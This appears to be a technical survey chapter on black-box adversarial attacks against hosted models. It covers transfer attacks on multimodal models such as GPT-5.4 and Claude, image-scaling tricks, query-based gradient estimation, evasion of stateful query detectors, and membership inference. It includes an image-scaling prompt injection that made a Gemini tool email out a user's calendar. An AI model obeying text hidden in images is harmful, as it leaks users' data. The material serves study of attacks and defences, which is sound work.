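Attackers use several surrogate models because part of each model's gradient is specific to that model. The attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) normally uses three CLIP encoders. With only one of them, its success rate dropped from about 45% to 6% against GPT-5.4 and from about 77% to 23% against Claude Opus 4.6.

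They also filter the gradient, on the theory that its finest patterns are the most specific to the surrogate. A mathematical transform splits the gradient into coarse and fine patterns, and the filter multiplies each by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. A pattern at the halfway point keeps about 35% of its strength. Filtering raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.0% to 44.5%, but on Gemini 3 Flash the attack did slightly better without the filter.

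Different models also focus on different parts of an image. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) illustrates this with ten encoders that highlight different regions of the same image. Its attack covers parts of the image, measures how much a multimodal model's description changes, and concentrates the perturbation where the change is greatest. The best success rate was 93% when the changes were measured on an open model, without querying the commercial target, and 97% when they were measured on the target itself. Querying the target beforehand therefore added little, at least in the best case.

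### Imitating a hosted classifier

An attacker who can't find a suitable public model can train one on the target's own answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and a company called MetaMind. They uploaded handwritten digits from MNIST, and each service trained a classifier automatically without revealing its parameters. The team then attacked these classifiers using only the labels they returned, in a few steps:

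1. Collect about 100 digits and have the hosted model label them.
2. Train a small surrogate on those labels.
3. For each digit, use the surrogate's gradient to find a direction in which its answer changes quickly, take a small step that way, and add the new image to the collection.
4. Have the hosted model label the new images, train the surrogate again, and repeat.

The collection doubles in every round, so three rounds starting from 100 digits take 100 × 2³ = 800 queries. The team also tried making new images by adding random noise, but surrogates trained on those learned very little. Steps along the gradient produce images in regions where the answer is sensitive to the input, which are the most important regions for the surrogate to copy.

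After 800 queries, the team used a logistic-regression surrogate to alter 10,000 test digits with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's misclassified 88.94%. But the task was very simple, with ten classes and 28-by-28 greyscale images, and the attack could change each pixel by about 76 of 255 brightness steps. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was also a logistic regression, which is too simple to learn much resistance. Both models also misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

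MetaMind's deep network, which more closely resembles today's services, misclassified up to 84.24% of the altered digits, even though the surrogate used to compute them recognised only 81.20% of normal digits. Another surrogate, whose training started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn with a laptop trackpad, was only 67% accurate, yet MetaMind's network misclassified up to 78.72% of the images computed on it. A surrogate can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still be useful to an attacker, as long as its decision boundaries are similar to the target's.

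Papernot and colleagues also attacked defended digit classifiers on their own computers. A classifier adversarially trained with ε = 0.15 still misclassified 71.25% of transferred images at a perturbation size of 0.4, while training with ε = 0.3 cut this to 10.30%. A defence that only flattened the gradient around the training images failed because the attack used the surrogate's gradient instead.

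### Four commercial vision services

A classifier for ten digits is a poor proxy for a service that recognises thousands of everyday objects. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings, then applied each setting to the same 200 photographs to produce 36,000 altered images for object recognition.

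It was hard to decide which answers were wrong. Rekognition labeled one photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checked only whether the top label was "baseball" would count an error. The services' label sets also differ from one another and are much larger than the surrogates'.

The team therefore reviewed every service's labels for the original photographs and chose by hand which ones fitted each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% from Google and Amazon, or below 10% from Alibaba and Baidu, whose services often give low scores. An altered image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained.

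Across the settings that used ResNet surrogates, the mean misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. The services returned a label matching the surrogate's wrong answer in 2.9% to 10.0% of cases. Only on Alibaba were these matches more common than misclassifications, at 9.7%, which is possible because an answer can contain both the right label and the wrong one. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the services by these numbers, which depend on ten object classes and a hand-made dictionary. The averages include many poor attacks, so they better describe an attacker who picks a setting at random than one who knows which settings work.

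Some attacks that are very effective on a known model did badly against the cloud services. FGSM's single step transferred better than PGD's many steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, was among the worst. A long search on one surrogate probably fits the change too closely to that model. More accurate surrogates didn't always help either. Starting from a pretrained network made the surrogates about 5% more accurate, but the services then misclassified slightly fewer of the resulting images.

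The overall size of the change mattered much more, with its L2 norm showing a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate. To test this, the team dropped the gradient and moved every colour value up or down at random by 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. They tried up to 1,000 random patterns per image and stopped when one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images caused errors at rates from 16.5% on Amazon to 39.1% on Google, higher than many of the gradient attacks achieved under the same limit. Some of the errors in transfer studies may therefore come from ordinary damage to the picture rather than a weakness the models share.

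### Models that describe images

Recent studies avoid part of this problem by aiming for a particular wrong answer, which ordinary damage is unlikely to produce. Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures. They altered each photograph by at most 16/255 per colour value to move its features towards those of its target. The search took 300 steps and used three CLIP encoders, a small InternVL3 model and DINOv2 as surrogates.

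The attack compares images in two ways. It compares a single summary of each whole image, and it also groups the features of small patches into ten clusters per image and matches the clusters between images, giving less weight to those without a good counterpart. In a test on 100 image pairs and six commercial models, success fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without cluster matching, so the whole-image summary misses details that help the attack transfer.

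The researchers then asked each commercial model to describe both the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026 they tested five recent models with these results:

| Model | Targeted success | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
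| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% | 0.492 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% | 0.509 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 0.647 |

The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the attack by Li and colleagues, the best earlier method in this test. Newer models weren't consistently more robust. Claude Opus 5 did a little better than Claude Opus 4.8, on which the attack succeeded 82.2% of the time, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 77.6%.

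Preparing an image takes little computation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) needed about 109 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Their search starts with a coarse version of the target picture and adds finer detail later. It succeeded on 60.8% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7, again at a threshold of 0.5.

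Extra reasoning doesn't seem to protect the target model much. Yuan and colleagues repeated their attack on versions of three models that reason at length before answering. The success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. This is probably because the attack corrupts the image's features before the model starts reasoning from them. Software that acts on the model's output would have the same problem. For example, a shopping assistant that compares products by their photographs could reason well but be working from wrong descriptions.

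### How the criterion changes the result

A similarity of 0.5 is a lenient standard. Wang and colleagues, who used a similar protocol, told the judge to give a higher score when both descriptions had the same main subject, and to ignore fine details. If the target picture showed a brown dog asleep on a sofa, "a dog in a park" might well pass. That is still a serious failure if the photograph shows a bus, but it falls far short of making the model report whatever the attacker likes.

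The mean similarities limit how many of the successes could have passed a stricter test. Take GPT-5.6-Sol, where 61.4% of the pairs scored at least 0.5 and the mean was 0.509. Let q be the share that scored at least 0.9. The mean is smallest, for a given q, if those pairs scored exactly 0.9, the other successes exactly 0.5 and all the failures 0. This gives

0.9q + 0.5(0.614 − q) ≤ 0.509

and therefore q ≤ 0.505. At a threshold of 0.9, the success rate on GPT-5.6-Sol could have been at most about 51%. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 54% for Claude Opus 5 and 60% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The real rates were almost certainly lower, because scores would hardly ever fall into this extreme pattern.

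Success rates also depend on whether the attacker wants a specific wrong answer or any wrong answer. On GPT-5, Li and colleagues' method steered the description to the target in 88.0% of cases and away from the original content in 99.2%. On Claude 3.5, the figures were 8.2% and 66.7%. The attack usually stopped Claude 3.5 from describing the picture properly, so the first figure alone would overstate the model's robustness.

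Differences in perturbation limits make the results even harder to compare. Jia and colleagues ran an earlier attack, AdvDiffVLM, with its original settings and without the 16/255 limit, and it had an 11.2% success rate on GPT-5.4. Yuan and colleagues applied the limit, and the attack failed in all 100 attempts on the same model.

### Cleaning the image first

A provider could try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of doing this, using 100 pairs and six earlier commercial models. Without any defense, the attack succeeded more often on this smaller set than in the August tests, so the figures from the two experiments aren't comparable.

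| Treatment of the image | Mean attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 80.3% |
| Reducing each colour to 4 bits, or 16 levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation, which smooths small fluctuations but tries to keep edges | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the image | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood | 60.5% |
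| DISCO, a neural network that tries to restore the clean image | 58.7% |

Ordinary compression hardly helps, which makes sense because the attack already favours changes that survive distortion. Even the most effective processing of the inputs left more than half of the attacks working. Processing reduced the success of older attacks more. For example, the median filter cut the success rate of Li and colleagues' method from 69.0% to 38.2%.

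An attacker who knows or guesses the treatment can also include it among the transformations used in the search, as with the tailored attacks in the previous section. The protection may therefore be weaker than it appears in the table. Heavy filtering, for example with a median filter, could also erase a hairline fracture or a tiny nodule from a scan along with the perturbation, so a hospital would have to check how filtering affects ordinary diagnoses.

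### Pictures that change when the service shrinks them

Resizing can spoil a transfer attack, but it also makes another attack possible. If a service shrinks a picture from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 256 by 256 with nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, it keeps only one pixel from each block of sixteen. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can set them to form a different picture. The other 94% of the pixels still show the original, so a person looking at the full-size file may notice only a faint speckle.

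For instance, all sixteen pixels in a bright block might have a brightness of 200. If the attacker changes only the one pixel that survives scaling to 40, the block's average brightness falls to 190, which is hard to see from a normal distance, but the shrunken image has a dark pixel there. Bilinear scaling, another common method, often blends only the four nearest pixels for each output pixel. The other twelve then have no effect, so a similar trick works.

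In an image-scaling attack, the model receives a shrunken picture that differs from the one a person sees. The model may describe the shrunken picture correctly, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. The attacker needs only a good guess about the scaling method and output size, not a surrogate model or the target model's gradients. Any model behind the same scaling step is exposed, however robust its training has made it.

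Xiao and colleagues described image-scaling attacks in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019) and made them work on image services from Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, even though the services hid the details of their scaling. Multimodal models have made the problem more serious, because the hidden picture can contain written instructions. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several of Google's Gemini products in *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025). In one case, text that appeared only after scaling led a Gemini tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside email address.

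The remedies are much simpler than those for adversarial examples. A service can refuse oversized images or, if it has to shrink them, average all the pixels in each block so that no small group determines the result. To turn the block in the example from 200 to 40, the attacker would then have to darken the whole block, which people would notice. The service can also show users the exact image that the model receives, and ask for confirmation before the model acts on anything it has read in a picture.

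## Finding a harmful perturbation by querying the hosted model

A transfer attack fails when the surrogate and the target have different weaknesses. In a query attack, the attacker sends the hosted model many slightly different versions of an image and uses its outputs to work out which changes bring it closer to an error. The attacker needs no surrogate, but the provider receives every query and can charge for and examine it.

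### Turning scores into a gradient

If the service returns confidence scores, the simplest method is to raise one pixel value slightly, then lower it slightly, and compare the two scores. Doing this for all 150,528 values in the X-ray takes 301,056 queries. These queries would cost about $300 at Rekognition's list price and produce only one gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once, in random directions. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient as

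g = 1/(2nσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

P is the score for the class the attacker wants, σ is a small distance, and u₁ to uₙ are random directions whose entries come from a normal distribution. Each direction's weight is proportional to the change it causes in the score, so directions that lower the score get negative weights.

Take an image with only two pixels, both at 0.5, to which the model gives a score of 0.30 for the wrong class. The attacker sets σ = 0.1 and draws the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 2). Steps forwards and backwards along the first direction return scores of 0.32 and 0.28, a difference of 0.04. Along the second they return 0.22 and 0.38, a difference of −0.16. The estimate is

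g = 2.5 × [0.04 × (1, 1) − 0.16 × (−1, 2)] = (0.5, −0.7)

so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second. With a step of 0.01 the image becomes (0.51, 0.49). These scores fit a true gradient of (0.4, −0.2), so the estimate exaggerates the second pixel's effect. But the signs are right, and PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the signs.

Estimating the gradient from random changes saves nothing when it takes four queries for a two-pixel image, but it does save queries on large images. Ilyas and colleagues used a population of 50 random changes per estimate on images with 268,203 values. In theory, the cosine similarity between such an estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match. The attack still works because many slightly helpful steps add up, and because it carries part of each step into the next, which averages out some of the errors.

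### Searching at random

An attacker who can see the model's scores can also work without the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) pick a direction at random and add a small step along it to the image. If the score for the correct class falls, they keep the change. If not, they try the opposite step, and if that fails too, they move on to another direction. This attack, SimBA, takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

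The directions are at right angles to one another, so no step undoes an earlier one, and T accepted steps of length 0.2 produce a total change with an L2 size of 0.2√T, or 4 after 400 steps. A direction can be a single pixel value or a smooth wave across the whole picture. In tests on ImageNet photographs, 98% of the waves lowered the correct class's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the single-pixel changes. Waves therefore usually needed fewer queries, with a median of 582 against 944. In targeted attacks, however, waves failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while single-pixel changes eventually worked on all of them.

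Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a random search designed mainly around the L∞ budget, and is part of AutoAttack. It starts with vertical stripes that move each colour value up or down by the full ε. It then chooses a square at a random position, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search goes on. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide.

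Each attempt uses almost the whole perturbation budget, so the search uses no queries to build up the perturbation gradually. On ImageNet classifiers, it took 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack.

### When the service returns only a label

When the hosted model returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Attackers get around this by working at the decision boundary, where small changes can alter the label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) break several of these attacks down into their steps in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*.

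Suppose the attacker wants the X-ray service to classify a pneumonia scan as healthy. HopSkipJump starts from a different scan that the service already classifies as healthy, and blends the two. If an equal blend is classified as healthy, the boundary lies closer to the pneumonia scan, so the next query might be a blend with 75% of the pneumonia scan. If that is classified as pneumonia, the next blend uses 62.5%. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the scans.

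At this point the blend is visibly two overlaid images, so a person would notice it. To improve it, the attacker adds small random changes rᵢ to the boundary image and records zᵢ = +1 when the model answers "healthy" and −1 when it answers "pneumonia". The average of zᵢrᵢ estimates the direction that leads most directly from the boundary into the healthy region. For example, if the change (1, 0) gives "healthy" and (0, 1) gives "pneumonia", the average is (0.5, −0.5). The attacker moves the image in that direction, halving the step if the model no longer answers "healthy", and then bisects again towards the original scan. This usually finds a boundary point nearer to the original, and the attacker repeats the cycle until the difference is small enough.

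The older Boundary Attack takes a small random step along the boundary, keeps it if the label is still wrong, and then takes a small step towards the original input, all without estimating the slope. The first version required more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

### Skiers that became a dog

Google Cloud Vision gave attackers more than bare labels but less than a full set of scores. It returned a varying number of labels for each picture, with confidence scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, and Google did not publish the full list of labels. An attacker who wanted a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" had no score for "dog" to improve, because the service did not return that label.

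Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of a dog. They alternated between moving it closer to the skiing photograph and using NES to raise the score for "dog", always keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final image differed from the skiing photograph by at most 0.1 per colour value, or about 25 brightness steps. It looked like the skiers, but the service returned "Dog" at 91% and "Snow" at 84%.

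Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimated that this single example had taken about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. By March 2019 Google had retrained the service, and the image no longer fooled it. Juuti and colleagues took gradients from surrogate models instead and produced a new targeted example with about 500 queries.

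*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019 and allowed 1,800 queries a minute. At that price and rate, 20,000 queries would have cost $30 and taken at least 11 minutes. They would cost $20 at Rekognition's list price.

Guo and colleagues tested the same Google service on 50 images, which gives a better idea of how often an attack succeeds. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the top three labels, whatever replaced them. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images after 5,000 calls, or $7.50 per image. Removing labels is easier than producing a chosen one, so the two results don't show that one method is better.

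### Comparing query counts fairly

Query counts depend heavily on the dataset, the size of the allowed change and the goal. Ilyas and colleagues kept these fixed and varied what the model returned. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.05, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. The last two columns apply Google's 2019 price and rate limit to their median query counts.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost | Shortest time |
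|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 | 6 minutes |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 | 28 minutes |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 25 hours |

The label-only attack needs so many queries because it replaces the missing score with a count. It sends 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counts how many get the label the attacker wants. It repeats this for each of 50 random changes to the image, so one gradient estimate takes at least 2,500 queries.

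Debenedetti and colleagues compared newer label-only attacks on another ImageNet classifier. Any wrong label counted as success, which makes the task much easier. The table gives the median number of queries until the typical perturbation reached the stated size.

| Attack | Perturbation size | Total queries | Queries that returned the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
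| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

OPT measures the distance to the decision boundary along many random directions, while Sign-OPT only checks whether each direction brings the boundary closer. RayS moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, which suits an L∞ budget, and tries reversing the direction of change for whole rectangles of pixels at a time.

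A stricter limit on perturbation size can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Guo and colleagues list the Boundary Attack at an average of 123,407 queries on ImageNet, 27 times the figure above, for perturbations with an average L2 size of 5.98. Part of the gap comes from different settings, and part from comparing an average with a median, because a few very difficult images raise an average more than a median. A query count is therefore of little use for judging how exposed a service is unless the perturbation size is also given.

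### What the provider can withhold

A provider can return fewer digits, drop the low-ranked labels or hide the scores altogether. Rounding can hide the small score differences that NES uses. In the two-pixel example, reducing σ to 0.001 would give scores of 0.3002 and 0.2998 along the first direction. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.30 for both, so the attacker would learn nothing from them. With σ = 0.1, the scores are 0.32 and 0.28, which still differ after rounding. But a real model is less linear over longer distances, so the estimate gets worse and the attacker will probably need more queries.

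Dropping the low-ranked labels can hide the attacker's target class, as it did with the skiers. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, showing only the top label and its score raised the median query count about fourfold. Hiding the score as well raised it to 234 times the original, but 90% of the attacks still succeeded. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, RayS can succeed with a few hundred queries and no scores.

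None of these restrictions changes the model's decision boundary. If two scans get different labels, the label must change somewhere between them, and the attacker can find that point by bisection. Withholding scores also has a price for honest customers. Without a confidence score, the hospital can't send doubtful scans to a radiologist. (A later section covers whether hiding scores protects the training data.)

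### Queries that count against the attacker

Counting all queries equally makes sense if the attacker only pays a fee for each one. But many services use a classifier to block forbidden content, and an upload that the classifier flags can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a different measure:

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged query. In an ImageNet test with the original label as the forbidden one, at least half of each attack's queries returned that label, including 84% of the Boundary Attack's queries.

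An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,000 positions. Bisection takes ten queries, about half of them flagged. Moving step by step from the permitted side takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. Searching in coarse steps and then fine ones takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

The team used this idea to modify RayS and tested it with 200 pictures on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images. To reach a typical perturbation of 32/255, the modified attack made 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged, while the original made 225, of which 172 were flagged. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the modified attack costs less than half as much as the original.

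Meta's 2023 rules blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations. On a platform with such a policy, the modified attack would use up about 12 accounts and the original about 25. The detector imposed no such penalties, so these numbers are estimates.

The perturbations were visible, at four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They may have been this large partly because a real service accepts only whole brightness steps, whereas laboratory attacks often measure much finer differences. For L2 budgets, the reduction in flagged queries usually didn't justify the increase in total queries. The modified attacks with the fewest flagged queries made 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which Debenedetti and colleagues think is probably impractical.

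This asymmetry protects content filters more than it protects the X-ray service. Hospitals are supposed to upload pneumonia scans, so a "pneumonia" result can't count as a violation.

### Recognising an attack from its queries

A provider can also look for queries that closely resemble one another. Stateful detection does this by comparing each new query with a record of recent ones. Chen and colleagues introduced the first such defence against adversarial examples. Their detector uses a small neural network to turn each image into a fingerprint of 256 numbers. The network is trained to give similar fingerprints to an image and a rotated or brightened copy of it. The detector averages the distances from a new fingerprint to the 50 nearest ones from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the provider closes the account.

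On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average to produce a chosen wrong label and set off 288 alarms. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks succeeded every time, but an attacker would have had to open hundreds or thousands of accounts for one image. Even the most effective attack the researchers tailored to their own detector set off 97 alarms on average.

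An attacker with only one account could wait for old fingerprints to expire. If the provider keeps them for 100 hours, avoiding 97 alarms this way would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. Storing fingerprints for that long costs little. A customer who used Google's full rate limit for 100 hours would generate 10.8 million fingerprints, which take up 5.5 gigabytes and would have cost 14 cents a month to store in 2019.

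False alarms are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photos would trigger an alarm. At that rate, a hospital uploading 1,000 scans a day would set off about one false alarm a day, and could lose its account almost immediately. Chest X-rays also look much more alike than CIFAR-10 photos do, so they would probably need a stricter definition of "similar".

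Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why a provider can't simply tune this problem away. Let H(x) be the fingerprint of an image x, δ the attacker's random change and τ the threshold. Then

detection rate = Pr[ ‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ ]

false-alarm rate = Pr[ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ ]

where x₁ and x₂ are two unrelated, innocent images. The same τ appears in both lines, so a higher threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest customers. The trade-off is better when innocent images are very different from one another, and worse when the attacker makes larger random changes.

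Hooda and colleagues measured this for two newer detectors, mostly on sets of a million images. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely and turns short stretches of them into codes, then counts how many codes two images share. PIHA blurs the image, keeps only the hues and records local patterns. On ImageNet, both did poorly when the standard deviation of the attacker's changes exceeded 0.01. But the larger changes that avoided detection also gave the attacker a less useful gradient.

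A detector that compares only queries from the same account misses an attack spread over many accounts. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing queries from all customers, but this also makes harmless images more likely to match.

Stateful detection also misses transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues combined their detector with adversarial training on examples computed on several other models. This cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector is designed for attackers who want to alter a particular image. An attacker who would accept any mistake could upload ordinary photos to the team's original classifier, which was 92% accurate, and expect an error after about 13.

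### Adding the trend in the scores

Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence have since defeated several stateful detectors. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, respond by combining the similarity of the images with drift in the model's confidence. Confidence tends to drift in a query attack because each image depends on earlier answers. Pictures from a security camera may also look almost identical, but the model's confidence in them usually goes up and down without a pattern.

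Their detector first groups similar queries, using secret random choices that make it harder for an attacker to learn exactly what counts as similar. Once a group has at least 15 queries, a statistical test checks whether earlier confidence scores help predict later ones. This test removes many false alarms, so the grouping step can use a looser definition of similarity. The provider can run the test even if customers see only labels, because the provider has the scores internally.

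Lee and colleagues tested the detector on sequences of 50 queries from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 benign ones, which included camera footage and noisy copies of one picture. Blacklight with its default settings also caught every attack, but it wrongly flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences. Retuning it to avoid false alarms reduced its detections to 53 of 100 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

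The results were slightly worse when the team mixed attack queries into a long stream of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the false-positive rate averaged 6% and reached 9% for one attack, compared with an average of 42% for Blacklight. The paper defines this rate inconsistently, so 6% could be the share of innocent queries that the detector flagged or the share of flagged queries that were innocent. The difference matters to a provider because the first definition would mean 60 false alarms a day for a hospital with 1,000 daily scans.

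The team also tested attacks that adapt to the detector, using 20 images from each dataset. None succeeded within 50,000 queries, while the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet images. This is encouraging, but 50,000 queries is only about twice what HopSkipJump needs without any defence, by the team's figures, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with more queries could still work. The attacks also targeted only the similarity check, so the experiment doesn't show how well the trend test would work against an attacker who tries to disguise the drift.

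Innocent queries can also show a trend. If a doctor uploads successive frames of an ultrasound video as a tumour comes into view, the images will be similar and the model's confidence will probably rise steadily. The camera footage in the tests may not have included many such cases, so a medical provider would need to measure false alarms on its own customers' data before closing any accounts.

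## Reconstructing training data from a classifier's answers

Queries can also reveal something about the data behind a model. Accounts of these attacks often confuse four different results, which for the X-ray service would be:

| Attack | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A missing fact about a known patient, such as whether she smokes |
| Model inversion | What a typical scan in a chosen class looks like |
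| Exact reconstruction | A particular scan from the training set |
| Membership inference | Whether a scan the attacker already has was in the training set |

Some papers use "model inversion" for attribute inference as well.

### Inferring a missing attribute

Suppose a hosted model recommends drug doses, and an attacker knows a patient's dose and everything in his record except whether he carries a certain gene variant. About 30% of people carry it. By studying the model's answers for both versions of the record, the attacker estimates that the model would give this dose with a probability of 0.8 if he were a carrier and 0.2 if he weren't. Bayes' rule then gives

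P(carrier | dose) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The probability has more than doubled, but the same calculation would work for a patient whose record the model never used. Measuring how much the model reveals about this patient in particular requires comparing it with a model trained without his record. If that second model gave probabilities of 0.78 and 0.22, the calculation would give 0.60. About 0.30 of the 0.33 rise would then come from a general link between the gene and the dose, and only 0.03 from the patient's own record.

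In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues argue that leaving a patient's record out of the training data would hardly have protected him from an attack that Fredrikson and colleagues published in 2014. The attack inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, and was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. The inference may still harm a patient who wanted to keep his genes private.

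### Deciding whether a record was in the training set

Membership inference avoids this problem because it concerns only the people whose data trained the model. Shokri and colleagues tested it on custom models from two cloud services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. Their attack uses the fact that a model's scores often look different for records it has trained on. To learn the difference, the attacker builds "shadow models", which imitate the target but have known training data:

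1. Use the same service to train several shadow models on records similar to the target's.
2. Query each shadow model with records from its own training set and with other records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
3. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
4. Send the record of interest to the target model and give its scores to this classifier.

The main test used 10,000 shoppers' records, each with 600 yes-or-no entries for products, and the models sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles. Half of the records the team tested were members of the training set, so guessing would give a precision (the share of "member" verdicts that are right) of 50%. The attack's median precision across the 100 classes was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's model with default settings, and the attack found nearly all the members.

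Google's model was right about 99.9% of its training records but only 65.6% of new ones, a gap known as overfitting. However, overfitting doesn't fully explain the attack's precision. With other settings, Amazon's model had a larger gap, 100% against 50.4%, but the attack's median precision was 84%, lower than on Google's model. Precision also depended on the number of classes. When the team sorted the same kind of records into two classes instead of 100, the attack's overall precision on Google's service fell from 93.5% to 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

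The team also had Google's service train a model on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas to predict each patient's main procedure. The attack's overall precision was 65.7%, but it exceeded 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures.

These figures depend on half the candidates being members. At 94% precision, with nearly every member found, the attack wrongly flags about 6% of non-members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, false alarms would far outnumber members, and precision would drop to about 14%.

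An attacker also needs suitable records for the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the target's scores to search for artificial records, with an average of 156 queries per record. At that rate, making 30,000 records would take about 4.7 million queries. The resulting attack had a precision of 89.6% on the shopping data but found only 52.6% of the members.

Returning less detail gives limited protection. The team measured this on networks it had trained itself:

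| What the model returns | Attack accuracy, purchases | Attack accuracy, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| Top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
| Top label and its score | 89% | 82% |
| Top label only | 66% | 73% |

Even bare labels give something away, because the model makes different mistakes on members and non-members.

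### From a name to a face

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face recognition models. Given only a person's name, they searched for an image that the model would assign to that person with full confidence, using filters to reduce noise and sharpen the image. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports that the attack needed only black-box access and produced recognisable faces.

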